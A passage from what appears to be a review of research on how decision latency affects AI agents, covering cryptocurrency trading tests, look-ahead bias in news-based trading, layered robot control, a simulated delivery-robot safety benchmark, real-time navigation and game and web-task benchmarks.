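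1. A backtest of all 32 methods on prices from 2025.
2. Paper trading of 14 methods on the exchange OKX from 4 June to 21 September 2026.
3. Live trading of four methods with real money from 24 August to 21 September.

The ranking reversed between the backtest and paper trading. In the 2025 backtest, 23 of the 24 machine-learning models made money and none of the other methods did. In paper trading, only two of the eight remaining machine-learning models made money, while all six other methods did. Latency cannot explain this, because the slower methods improved. The market and some settings had also changed. The 2025 backtests of DeepSeek and Qwen, two of the language-model methods, used tenfold leverage, which multiplies gains and losses by ten. Their paper accounts used twofold leverage and put at most 15% of the account into any one coin.

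To remove the effect of the market, the researchers also ran the backtest over the weeks of paper trading. The two returns differed by an average of 6.25 percentage points per method, regardless of which was higher. Ten of the 14 methods did better in paper trading, and the average return was 4.3 points higher there, or 2.6 without Qwen, which made 11.4% in the backtest and 37.8% in paper trading. If each method were equally likely to do better in either test, at least 10 of 14 would do better in paper trading about 9% of the time. Methods that trade the same coins in the same weeks also tend to err together, so these results are weak evidence that paper trading gives higher returns, and no evidence that the backtest was too optimistic.

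For the four weeks of live trading, all three kinds of result are available:

| Method | Backtest | Paper trading | Live trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (neural network) | −2.3% | −0.5% | −0.3% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | −3.6% | 0.3% | −0.8% |
| TRA (neural network) | −9.2% | −10.8% | −14.7% |
| Qwen (language model) | 6.2% | 10.1% | 3.7% |
| Holding Bitcoin | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% |

None of the four methods beat holding Bitcoin in the backtest, on paper or with real money, so their decisions were already too weak before any delay. Three of the four did worse live than on paper, by up to 6.4 points, but two did better live than in the backtest. On average, paper returns differed from live returns by 2.9 points and backtest returns by 3.2. Four methods over four weeks are too few to generalise from.

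### Delays and the prices that orders received

The researchers also recorded the time between each decision and its execution, and the difference between the intended and executed prices. The paper's text gives these price differences in percent, but a table heading gives them in per mille (tenths of a percent).

Comparing the measured differences with ordinary price moves can show which unit is right. Bitcoin's annual volatility during paper trading was 41.8%, which implies a typical move of about 0.74 basis points in one second. The table shows the typical move over each delay beside the measured difference, read as per mille and converted to basis points.

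| Type of method | Mean delay | Mean price difference | Typical Bitcoin move during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (1 method) | 5.3 s | 2.7 bp | 1.7 bp |
| Machine learning (8) | 18.6 s | 3.6 bp | 3.2 bp |
| Language models (3) | 186.9 s | 14.8 bp | 10.2 bp |
| Agents (2) | 522.9 s | 17.9 bp | 17.0 bp |

The differences are almost certainly in per mille, because in that unit they are about as large as random price moves would make them. If they were in percent, they would be ten times as large, and a machine-learning order would fill 36 basis points from its intended price after 19 seconds, about 11 times the typical move.

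For the four live methods, the average price difference rose from 3.1 to 18.6 basis points in live trading, while the average delay rose only from 39 to 47 seconds. LSTM's delay fell from 28 to 11 seconds, but its price difference rose from 4 to 26 basis points. Qwen had the longest live delay, 151 seconds, and the smallest price difference. Something other than waiting must have caused most of the increase. A likely cause is the limited number of coins on offer at the best price in the real order book. The study does not report how often the difference went against the trader. If it always did, the average difference would cost almost twice as much as the 10-basis-point fee for buying or selling a coin.

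### How slow published agents are

Some published agents are slower than the language-model methods in that study. The October 2026 version of *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports a median time of over 240 seconds per decision for TradingAgents, an open-source framework in which several language-model agents play the roles of a trading firm's analysts, researchers and risk managers. The researchers measured this in five complete runs with the smallest supported model and the shortest reasoning setting, so other configurations would probably take longer. All 15 published designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed wait for model computation and data requests, and ten also wait for agents to exchange messages.

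For comparison, they list typical response times from other literature: under 0.1 milliseconds in high-frequency trading, under 0.1 seconds in algorithmic trading, about one second for trading within a day and about ten seconds for daily trading. TradingAgents is slower than all of these, but the list shows what traders commonly achieve, not how fast an agent must be. An agent that trades at the next opening after the US market closes has 17.5 hours to decide.

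A four-minute delay matters more when something unexpected happens while the agent holds a position. If a price collapses within two minutes, the collapse is over before the agent answers. None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model.

### Why longer delays did not mean larger gaps

Across the 14 methods in paper trading, the delay had almost no correlation with the size of the gap between backtest and paper returns (r ≈ 0.05). This measure ignores the gap's direction, although a harmful delay should push paper returns below the backtest. With the sign included, the published figures still give a correlation of only about 0.07. An agent that took nine minutes was no more likely to fall short of its backtest than a model that took 13 seconds. There are several possible reasons, most of which would not apply to a faster strategy.

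Most of the language-model methods and agents made decisions once every four hours or once a day. FinAgent, one of the two agents in paper trading, needed 501 seconds, or 3.5% of its four-hour interval. If its signal lost half its remaining value every four hours, the delay would reduce that value by 2.4%. FinGPT, a language-model method that scores news, took 417 seconds to carry out signals that the researchers had deliberately delayed by a day.

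*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six language models in 91 runs over three periods of the US stock market. No run had a statistically significant alpha, the return left after accounting for exposure to the market and to common investment styles. The agents tended to buy stocks with good news, but a stock's news score had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with its return relative to the market over the next five days. Acting late on such a signal would lose no money on average. All four live methods in the cryptocurrency study had negative alpha, so they may not have had an edge to lose to delay either.

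A language model can make different decisions each time it runs. Wang found that two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, nearly as much as the 6.25-point gap in the cryptocurrency study. The comparison is rough because Wang's study covered longer periods and different assets.

Qwen's 26.4-point gap also seems too large for delay alone to explain. Even if Qwen had reversed the largest position it could hold in all four coins at every decision, random price moves over 91 seconds would typically have added up to only about two points at Bitcoin's volatility. Its account volatility was 39.0% in paper trading and 20.8% in the backtest, which suggests that it held different positions and did not just trade at different prices. Averaging may account for part of this difference, since the researchers ran each language-model backtest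 three times and paper trading only once. The machine-learning models had an average gap of 4.9 points even with a fixed random seed, which the researchers do not explain.

With 14 methods, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.05 runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so the data don't rule out a substantial relationship. Only three methods had delays above 100 seconds, and they differed from the others in many ways besides speed. All 14 traded over the same 110 days, when Bitcoin rose by 30%.

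A better test would run one method several times over the same period, changing only the length of the delay. This is difficult with real money but easy in a simulator.

### Rankings under different execution rules

In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, Xue (2026) had twelve policies trade two simulated assets along identical price paths, with 12 decisions per run and ten paths for each kind of market. Five policies took their signals from language models. The other seven were classical strategies, such as buying recent winners or holding the same assets throughout.

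Xue filled the orders under six settings. In the near-ideal setting, orders fill immediately and completely. The default setting delays each order by one bar, the period that one row of price data covers, and adds a cost that grows with the price range within the bar. It also limits order size and lets orders move the price, but these rules hardly affected accounts of $100,000. Of the other four settings, one lengthens the delay to three bars, one widens the spread, one tightens the size limit, and one does all three and raises the price impact.

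In each setting, Xue ranked the policies by their Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so identical rankings give 1. The τ between the near-ideal and default settings was 0.82 in calm markets and 0.21 in volatile ones. The twelve policies form 66 pairs, of which about 6 changed order in calm markets and about 26 in volatile ones.

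In the volatile markets, classical strategies took the top five places under near-ideal execution, but policies based on language models took four of the top five under the default rules. Publishing only one of these rankings would mislead readers about which group trades better.

The 95% intervals for τ are wide and overlap slightly, running from 0.00 to 0.52 in the volatile markets and from 0.48 to 0.94 in the calm ones. Much of the change in ranking comes from estimating a standard deviation from only 12 returns. When Xue ranked the policies by total return, τ in the volatile markets was 0.70. In a version with 11 policies, τ rose from 0.24 with two assets to 0.85 with ten. The low τ therefore applies to short tests of similarly performing policies with few assets.

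In the volatile markets, a longer delay changed the ranking less. With three bars of delay instead of one, τ was 0.58, compared with 0.21 under the default rules. Xue's simulator cancels any order still waiting after the twelfth decision, so a three-bar delay can remove up to a quarter of the orders, which also changes how much each policy trades. Every policy had the same delay, whether it needed a microsecond or a minute to compute. The experiment therefore shows how a common delay affects different strategies, but it does not penalise slow models.

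*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* describes TradeArena, the trading-agent simulator on which Xue's policies ran. It includes the five-year test mentioned earlier, in which realistic execution removed most of the return from weekly trading. The two runs differ in much more than delay, since the realistic one also charges commissions, moves prices against the trader, limits orders to a share of the trading volume, and can reject orders or fill them in part. Turning off the risk controls was a separate experiment, so they were probably active in both runs. According to the paper, a delay of an hour or less does not dominate the returns of a strategy that trades weekly.

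A separate stress test comes closer to isolating delay. On 30 synthetic price histories, the same rule-based agent earned these average returns:

| Setting | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Ideal execution | 45.8% |
| Realistic execution | 40.6% |
| Realistic execution under latency stress | 29.5% |
| Buying and holding, realistic execution | 26.9% |

The latency stress lowered the return by 11 points, about twice as much as the step from ideal to realistic execution, and removed most of the agent's advantage over buying and holding. The agent had this advantage because the synthetic prices contain trends that a simple momentum rule can exploit. With real hourly prices of 51 American stocks, the same stress raised the return from −1.4% to 2.0%, but that test covered only 40 hours, so the direction of the change may be due to chance.

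### Headlines from after the close

Like an ignored delay, look-ahead bias (the use of information from the future) can make a backtest show a profit that disappears in live trading. Faster computing can help only with the delay. Published studies often do not give readers enough information to tell the two problems apart. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies of language models in trading. None of the 14 to which the question applied fully documented when each kind of information became available and when the resulting orders filled. Seven of the 14 reported nothing about trading costs.

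Wang measured how much the timing of news can be worth, using a fixed rule and 56 large American stocks between January and November 2026. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat earnings estimates or raised its outlook, and bets against the stock after a miss or a cut. Wang ran it in two ways:

- **Joined by date.** Each headline belongs to the trading day with the same date, and the rule trades from that day's close to the next.
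- **Joined by publication time.** The rule can use a headline only after its publication, and it trades from the next opening.

| | Joined by date | Joined by publication time |
|---|---|---|
| All trades | +32.0 bp per trade | −6.7 bp per trade |
| The 178 headlines published after the close | +103.0 bp | −8.3 bp |

The 178 late headlines account for more than all of the first version's profit. If a company reports strong earnings at 16:05, the first version buys at the 16:00 closing price and collects the overnight rise. Even an agent that reacted instantly could not have bought at that price, because the news was not yet out.

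The first version reads the news too early and also trades at the earlier price. To separate these two errors, Wang gave two language-model agents the evening's headlines at the close but still filled their orders at the next opening. Over 18 paired runs, their total return was 1.4 points lower than that of agents with correctly timed news (95% interval for the difference, −4.4 to 1.9). Seeing the news early gave the agents no measurable gain because the opening price already reflected it.

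Even correctly timed news may lose its value quickly. In the 2026 data, the part of a headline's price move that remained an hour after publication was not measurably above zero. Agents that decide once every five trading days, as Wang's did, would gain nothing from such news by computing a few minutes faster.

To find leaks, Wang replays an agent's recorded answers in a copy of the market where random data replaces every price and headline after a chosen day. If anything the agent observes up to that day changes, information from the future has reached it. A leak that lasts one evening shows up only if the random data begins right after a day on which the agent decides. The check caught all 48 leaks that Wang had planted when the random data began right after decision days, but it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data when the random data began at fixed fractions of the period.

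This check cannot detect what a model remembers from its training. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved during 20-day windows of 2022, without giving it any data, its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For windows after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, and the interval included zero. Paper trading avoids both problems because the agent decides before the evening's headlines are published, and its model cannot have been trained on the next day's events.

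## Robots and simulated streets

A robot can fall over before a late motor command reaches it, whereas a late trading order usually still executes. How much delay a robot can tolerate depends on how fast its body and surroundings change.

### Control rates and layers

A robot's control rate is the number of commands it carries out per second, measured in hertz (Hz). At 50 Hz, a new command takes effect every 20 milliseconds. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected coding agents (language models that write and run programs) to 47 simulated robots. The control rates in their tasks range from 5 Hz for a mobile robot to 500 Hz for some robot arms.

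Legged robots need frequent commands because they have to correct their balance constantly. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, put the rate for controlling a legged robot's joints in real time at about 83 Hz, or one command every 12 milliseconds. The language models they tested answered 0.2 to 0.4 times per second, even without extended reasoning, so they would have to be 200 to 400 times faster. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator between model calls to see how well the models could control the robots when response time did not matter.

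Developers deal with the mismatch by layering programs that run at different speeds. A language model at the top may choose a goal every few seconds. A learned policy below it, such as a vision-language-action model (VLA), turns camera images into short movements. A motor controller at the bottom reads the joint sensors many times per second and drives the motors towards the latest target. In Wang and colleagues' simulated robots, for example, an agent can send a list of joint positions spaced up to half a second apart, and the controller fills in the motion between them.

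The lower layers correct only for what they sense. A motor controller can hold an arm up against gravity, and a walking controller can keep a robot upright, but neither can detect that a cup has moved or that a child has stepped in the way. The robot can't respond to those changes until its next decision based on a camera image.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes such a stack on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid. GPT-6 Astra set targets for the arm joints and sent commands to open or close the hands, and the robot picked up and dropped an object in two of three attempts. In a separate task, Astra steered the robot through the manufacturer's walking controller and succeeded in all three attempts. Astra did not have to keep the robot upright, which it was far too slow to do.

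A layered system saves time only if its fast layer can act without waiting for the slow one. The same team paired Astra with the VLA π0.5 on the simulated benchmark RoboDojo. Alone, π0.5 succeeded in 6.9% of attempts. When Astra set subgoals and π0.5 moved the robot directly, the rate was 5.8%. It rose to 25.8% when Astra reviewed the VLA's proposed actions four at a time before the robot carried them out. But the robot then has to wait for a language model after every four actions. The simulator pauses during that wait, so the delay doesn't affect the success rate.

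Dong and colleagues describe an alternative, AESOP, in which a fast detector on the robot calls a slow language model only when it finds an anomaly. GPT-4 took an average of 18.88 seconds to assess an anomaly, so the system keeps a safe fallback available while the model runs.

### What can wait and what cannot

A robot arm bolted to a table can stop at any point without falling. Berman and colleagues therefore expect a much smaller difference between paused and real-time results for such an arm than for a legged robot. If the objects on the table also stay still, a slow model mainly makes the task take longer. Dong and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra and ZAP, a smaller model, both succeeded in 96.7% of attempts on physical robots, but Astra averaged 397 seconds per task and ZAP 146.

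On a conveyor belt running at 10 centimetres per second, an object travels 2 centimetres in the 0.2 seconds a fast robot policy needs for a decision, and 2 metres in the 20 seconds a call to a large model can take. Dong and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Astra missed an object on a conveyor.

Robots that handle objects have even less time to react. An object that slips out of a gripper falls about 5 centimetres in the first tenth of a second and more than a metre in half a second, so a robot that takes seconds to decide cannot catch it. Unexpected contact can also end an attempt immediately. In the physical trials of *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, a safety system stopped one robot when its gripper touched the table as it folded thin cloth.

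Latency does not explain every failure in contact tasks. In those trials, Astra failed all 11 of its attempts to insert a plug, on three kinds of robot. Inserting a plug also takes precision, which language models often lack even when they have plenty of time. Wang and colleagues tested eight agents in a simulator that paused between requests. With only the robot's sensors, the agents failed at 80% of the assembly stages they reached. They failed at 34% when they could also read the exact state of the simulation and start again as often as they liked.

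Some scenes that look still are changing. The team behind the Astra trials also built a simulated apartment in which time passes while the model computes. Asked to cook an egg, Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. That decision took 8 seconds, but the robot didn't turn off the burner until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg had charred. A faster model would have shortened the 8 seconds, but most of the delay came from elsewhere, presumably from further decisions and the robot's movement.

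Waiting also strains the hardware. A finger joint on one of the physical robots reached 62 °C under load during repeated grasps, which interrupted the attempt. Another robot's torso overheated, which ended both of its attempts to collect flowers.

### Stopping and drifting between action chunks

A policy that outputs action chunks has to compute the next chunk at some point. If the robot finishes a chunk, takes a new image and only then computes, it stands still for the whole latency. With N actions per chunk, f actions per second and a latency of L seconds, the share of time it stands still is

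L / (N/f + L)

Wu and colleagues' physical robot, described earlier, took 127 milliseconds to start moving after capturing an image. With chunks of ten actions at 20 actions per second, it would move for half a second and then stop for 127 milliseconds, standing still 20% of the time. With the team's faster model, it would stand still 15% of the time. Chunks of 50 actions would reduce the original 20% to 5%, but the last action would be based on an image more than two and a half seconds old.

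The share of time a robot spends waiting grows quickly with slower models. At the 4.59 seconds per query that Qwen3.8-27B needed in RoboClock, a robot with half-second chunks would stand still 90% of the time. In the Astra trials on the physical humanoid, the model was also computing for about 90% of each run, and a single manipulation attempt took over an hour.

If the robot instead keeps carrying out the old chunk while the policy computes, it moves away from the position shown in the image the policy is using, as in the *Homeward* test described earlier. An arm moving at 20 centimetres per second travels about 2.5 centimetres in 127 milliseconds, and the new chunk may then pull it back by that distance. If the target is also moving, its movement adds to the error. Methods such as real-time chunking compute the next chunk while the current one runs, to try to avoid both the stop and the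 jump back.

### Eight models on a simulated street

In *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested how vision-language models, which take images and text as input, control delivery robots in a simulated city. The test has 36 routes on five maps, with scripted pedestrians, vehicles, loose objects, and patches of oil and water. For each decision, the model receives recent camera images and the direction of the next waypoint, then chooses one of 16 actions: a move of one, two or four metres, a turn, or a wait of one to three seconds.

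Xu and colleagues ran each of eight models twice on all 36 routes at the hardest level, once with the simulation paused during each model call and once with it running. This gave 288 matched pairs. An attempt counts as safe only if the robot arrives without any collision, contact with a hazard or traffic violation.

| Average over the 288 attempts | World paused during computation | World running |
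|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it safely | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per attempt | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| Of these, during computation | 0 | 34.3 |
| Of these, during movement | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Decisions per attempt | 46 | 60 |
| Latency per decision | 17.3 s | 18.9 s |

Only two of the 288 attempts were safe with the world running, compared with 57 when it paused. About 84% of the collisions happened while the model was computing, and nearly all of those were with pedestrians. Collisions during movement also roughly doubled, which is consistent with the robots acting on old images, though they also made more moves.

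Delay can hardly make an attempt fail in this test, so the completion rate did not fall. The robot has a limit of three decisions per metre of route but no time limit, and it can continue after colliding with a pedestrian. An attempt ends if a vehicle hits the robot, which accounts for every failure in the comparison, 25 with the world paused and 17 with it running.

The number of collisions is less reliable than the share of safe attempts. The simulator can count one long contact several times, and its pedestrians follow scripts, whereas real people would probably walk around a stationary robot. Neither problem can fully explain the drop in safe attempts, because a single contact makes an attempt unsafe, but the drop would probably have been smaller if the pedestrians had tried to avoid the robot.

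The ranking of the models also changed:

| Model | Latency per decision, world running | Collisions, paused | Collisions, running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.2 s | 4.5 | 20.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.8 s | 3.3 | 18.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.7 s | 2.5 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.2 s | 5.4 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.6 s | 2.8 | 33.0 |
| Inkling | 31.2 s | 1.2 | 36.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 38.2 s | 2.7 | 78.4 |
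| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp | 42.8 s | 4.0 | 71.0 |

Of the 28 pairs of models, 15 are in the opposite order in the two tests, so the paused ranking does not help predict the running one. Inkling had the fewest collisions with the world paused and came fifth with it running. Small differences in the table mean little, since collision counts varied a lot when Xu and colleagues repeated some routes with different pedestrians. DeepSeek's model averaged 55.1 collisions over eight routes, with a standard deviation of 19.3 across three repetitions.

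Most of the difference in collisions between the models comes from how long they compute. Multiplying latency by the number of decisions gives about 5 minutes of computing per attempt for Claude Sonnet 5 and 43 minutes for Grok 4.6. Every model had between about 1.5 and 3 collisions per minute of computing. Across the eight models, computing time averaged over three difficulty levels explains 93% of the variation in collisions, compared with 78% for latency alone. Inkling did better than its latency would suggest because its long moves required fewer decisions.

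Besides the clock, the two modes differed in the instructions given to the models. In the running mode, the models received a warning that long reasoning and long moves increase the risk from moving obstacles. In the paused mode, they were told that nothing moves during reasoning. The share of four-metre moves was 32.7% in the paused mode and 15.2% in the running mode, and shorter moves mean more decisions and more time spent computing. The extra decisions and computing time can account for only part of the increase in collisions. At the observed rate of 0.57 collisions during computation per decision, even the 46 decisions of the paused mode would have led to about 27 collisions.

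When Xu and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from each provider's default to the highest setting they tested, collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per attempt. Collisions during movement fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9, so the models may have chosen somewhat better actions, but collisions during computation rose from 34.3 to 56.1. For Claude Fable 5.1, the highest setting increased progress per decision from 1.69 to 1.88 metres, but it also increased latency from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds. GPT-5.6 Sol's collisions instead fell from 36.8 to 31.5, partly because it needed fewer decisions and its latency rose by only about three seconds.

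### Searching a home against the clock

Delay can also make a robot fail a task that has a time limit, even if nothing around it moves. *RTNav* reran six earlier methods for finding an object, such as a sink, in an unfamiliar simulated home. In the standard test, the robot has 500 steps and the simulator waits for each decision. In the real-time version, the simulator advances 30 times per second, and the robot has 500 seconds. A step forward takes one second, so a method that computed instantly could take 500 steps forward in either test.

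The table gives success rates over 2,000 searches in 20 homes:

| Method | Simulator waits | Real time |
|---|---|---|
| BeliefMapNav | 65.5% | 27.3% |
| TriHelper | 52.7% | 43.7% |
| VLFM | 52.6% | 51.3% |
| GAMap | 48.8% | 44.3% |
| L3MVN | 47.9% | 47.7% |
| OpenFMNav | 46.3% | 32.9% |

The method that performed best in the standard test performed worst in real time. VLFM and L3MVN, which use lighter models, lost almost nothing. The homes are static, so an old image of a room remains correct, and the loss comes mainly from robots running out of time while they compute. On a smaller set of searches, the researchers' version of the standard test reproduced each method's original actions, so a software difference is unlikely to explain the loss.

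RTNav, the researchers' own method, lets the layers run independently. An object detector examines about 15 images per second while the robot keeps moving, and a slower vision-language model decides only which unexplored area to visit next and whether a detected object is the target. RTNav found the target in 61.8% of the real-time searches, 10.5 percentage points more than VLFM. The researchers did not report a version of RTNav that waits for each decision, so some of that gain may come from its choice of models. On a second set of searches, replacing the vision-language model with a smaller one from the same family cut success from 72.3% to 37.8%.

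### Catching, hitting and playing soccer

In tasks with moving balls and opponents, a slow agent loses time, and its observations also go out of date. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang and colleagues gave coding agents 54 difficult tasks of this kind, such as catching thrown balls and playing table tennis. In the real-time version, the robot holds its last target when it runs out of commands.

| Agent | Solved, paused | Solved, real time |
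|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 of 54 | 17 of 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 of 54 | 5 of 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 of 54 | 4 of 54 |

Each agent attempted each task once in each version, and some results would change on a second attempt, so Astra's drop of six tasks is weak evidence by itself. All three agents did worse, which is stronger evidence. The real-time version also gives agents extra time in places, because simulations that need a lot of computing run at a fixed fraction of real speed.

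The agents worked differently in real time. In a sample of attempts with the paused simulator, they controlled the robot directly 61% of the time, sending one action chunk and looking at the result before choosing the next. In real time, they wrote a program to move the robot in 97% of attempts, and in 82% this program ran the control loop itself, so the agent did not have to call the language model for every movement. This may explain how Astra solved 17 tasks despite taking seconds to answer.

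A learned policy can also serve as the fast layer. In a soccer match between humanoid robots, agents with a graphics processor and a training library trained a policy in seven of eight real-time attempts, and one of those attempts won. Without these tools, none of eight attempts won. The two versions also differed in other ways, including an example of training in the instructions, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

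### Checks on physical robots

Researchers have barely checked these comparisons on hardware. Xu and colleagues ran RT-Safe only in simulation. RTNav shows a physical robot finding a sink but gives no success rates for physical searches. In one demonstration by Wang and colleagues, two agents guided a loop along a wire with a real robot arm. RoboClock's small test on a physical arm, described earlier, gave only weak support for its simulated ranking.

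The largest set of physical trials here tested GPT-6 Astra on eight robot set-ups. Astra moved rigid objects successfully in 17 of 18 attempts, which matches the simulated results. It folded cloth in two of four attempts on one arm and completed 9 of 23 navigation and search tasks on a wheeled robot. These trials differ from the simulated ones in several ways besides running in real time. For example, Astra could study demonstrations of the task beforehand in most of the simulated tests, but it had none on the robots. The results therefore show which tasks were hard, but not how much of the difficulty came from latency.

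The trials do show that a physical robot cannot use extra time to improve its success rate as easily as a simulated one can. On RoboDojo, allowing ten times as many steps roughly tripled Astra's success rate, to 81.9%. An average attempt then took more than three hours. The physical robots usually had 60 minutes, and a dropped object, a safety stop or an overheated motor could end an attempt sooner.

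Physical robots also fail in ways that pausing would not prevent. Berman and colleagues asked several models to walk a four-legged Unitree Go2 around an office corridor, using a ready-made walking controller. None made it all the way around. The team attributes this mainly to poor vision and memory. Some models passed the opening to the next corridor without recognising it, and others believed they had turned into it when they had not. In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 saw a small bin ahead, wrongly judged that it was to the left, and walked the robot into it.

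## Language-model agents in games and computer tasks that keep running

Unlike a real street, games and web pages can be paused, so researchers can test an agent on the same task with the environment either paused while the agent decides or left running. The comparison is informative about delay only if the agent can do the task with unlimited time, and early language-model agents often could not.

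### VideoGameBench and its paused version

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on ten games from the 1990s, including the shooter *Doom II* and the adventure *The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening*. Each model received screenshots, the controls and the aim of the game, and the game kept running while the model chose a button. A model's score on a game is the share it had completed at the last checkpoint it reached. The models answered so slowly that the game had often changed before their actions arrived. The team therefore added VideoGameBench Lite, which pauses the game during each model call, and tested it on three of the ten games.

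Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best models, each completed 0.48% of the full benchmark and 1.6% of the paused version. In both versions, each reached one checkpoint, 4.8% of the way through *Kirby's Dream Land*, and scored zero on every other game. The paused score is higher only because it averages over three games instead of ten. Of the seven models, only GPT-4o reached a checkpoint with pausing that it missed without it.

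Zhang and colleagues also scored the runs by hand in finer detail. They found that every model did considerably better with the pause, but none got past the beginning of any game. Many of the mistakes had nothing to do with time. In *Doom II*, Gemini 2.0 Flash used all its ammunition on a dead enemy that it had identified as alive. In *Link's Awakening*, the models correctly located the door at the bottom of the screen but kept pressing "down" wherever the character stood. Comparing play with and without the pause has since become more informative because models are stronger.

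### Fifty tasks under three clocks

Two benchmarks from 2026 have almost the same name. Jingyu Tang and colleagues built *Realtime-Bench*, with a hyphen, and Pan and colleagues built RealtimeBench, which includes the fatal Snake turn described earlier. They use different tasks and scoring, so their scores are not comparable.

Tang's benchmark has 30 tasks on imitation websites and 20 in games. One task is to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600, and another is to steer a snake until it has eaten five apples. The agent receives at most one screenshot per second, with labels on everything it can click.

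GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort did best of the 12 models when the clock ran in real time, solving 42%, 42% and 44% of the tasks in three runs. No other model averaged more than 28%. Astra solved the same 36% of tasks in every run, and this figure matters more for tasks such as buying a scarce ticket, where the agent has one chance.

Tang and colleagues ran six of the models under the paused, token and wall clocks described earlier. For two of these models, the table gives the share of tasks each one solved. Each figure comes from one run, so each task accounts for two percentage points.

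| Model and reasoning effort | Paused | Token clock | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 60% | 54% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 70% | 34% | 24% |

With the clock running, Claude Opus 5 at high effort failed four of every five tasks that it could solve with the clock stopped. The token clock, which counts the text a model writes but not serving delays, gives a rough idea of why. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort lost only 6 points on the token clock and another 26 on the wall clock, so most of its loss came from delays that the token clock leaves out. At high effort, its longer answers alone accounted for a loss of 36 points.

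A GPT-6 Astra judge sorted 2,326 failures in wall-clock runs by their main cause. It attributed 41% to timing: 19% to reasoning for too long, 13% to acting when the agent should have waited or waiting when it should have acted, and 9% to missing a change on the screen. In another 21%, the agent did not finish, sometimes because the server was slow, so timing may account for more than 41% of failures. The judge was also one of the tested models, and nobody reports checking its labels against human ones.

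### People against agents

Tang and colleagues also recruited 27 people, who made five attempts at each task with a mouse and keyboard. People succeeded in 72.0% of the game attempts, compared with 31.7% for the best agent. On the websites, people succeeded in only 7.3% of attempts, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Over all 50 tasks, people succeeded in 33% of attempts, less than GPT-6 Astra but more than any other model.

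The game results fit the difference in speed. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. The web tasks depend more on understanding rules, such as which orders to cancel and under what conditions. Participants had unlimited time to read the instructions before starting, but they had to apply them against a countdown and without the list of clickable elements that the agents had. Some of the web deadlines may be too short for a person new to the site, so the 7.3% is a poor measure of how well people handle changing web pages in general.

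In nine of the 15 agent benchmarks compared by Pan and colleagues, the environment pauses while the model computes. Gaia2, by Froger and colleagues, is one of four that fully measure how delay changes the outcome. Its 1,120 scenarios run on a simulated clock, with events continuing while the agent computes. According to the same comparison, Gaia2 has only a partial counterpart with the clock stopped, which makes it harder to tell whether an agent failed because it decided too late or because it decided poorly.

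### Six games at live speed

Pan's benchmark has 180 tasks in six kinds of game: Mario, Snake, Tetris, Temple (dodging obstacles while running), River (steering and shooting from a plane) and Bird (flapping through gaps between pipes). The agents receive the game state as text, so the test excludes the time and errors involved in reading a screen. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures progress towards a fixed target, such as 25 pipes in Bird or 85 pieces of food in Snake.

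Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1 Sol, which took 19 seconds per response on average, with the decision model Jev, which took about half a second. Both played ten test tasks of each kind.

| Game | GPT-6.1 Sol, paused | GPT-6.1 Sol, running | Jev, paused | Jev, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 |
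| Temple | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 |
| River | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 |
| Bird | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 1.5 | 28.3 | 13.5 |

GPT-6.1 Sol won five of the six paused games and lost all six running ones. In Tetris, its median answer took 31 seconds, while a piece falls one row every 0.2 to 0.45 seconds. Even at the slowest speed, a piece would fall about 69 rows in that time, so on a standard board of 20 rows at least three pieces would land before the first answer arrived.

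Jev's average score fell by about half when the games ran instead of pausing. It fell further when they ran faster, to 10.9 at one and a half times normal speed and 6.6 at twice normal speed. Bird was the exception, with almost the same score paused and running. Pan and colleagues suggest that the controls explain this, because the agent chooses a whole schedule of flaps, which the game follows until the next choice. That is a sensible default, but it was not enough for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose median response in Bird took 5.5 seconds. Jev also scored badly in Bird when the game was paused, so its score had little room to fall.

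### Missions that can wait and missions that cannot

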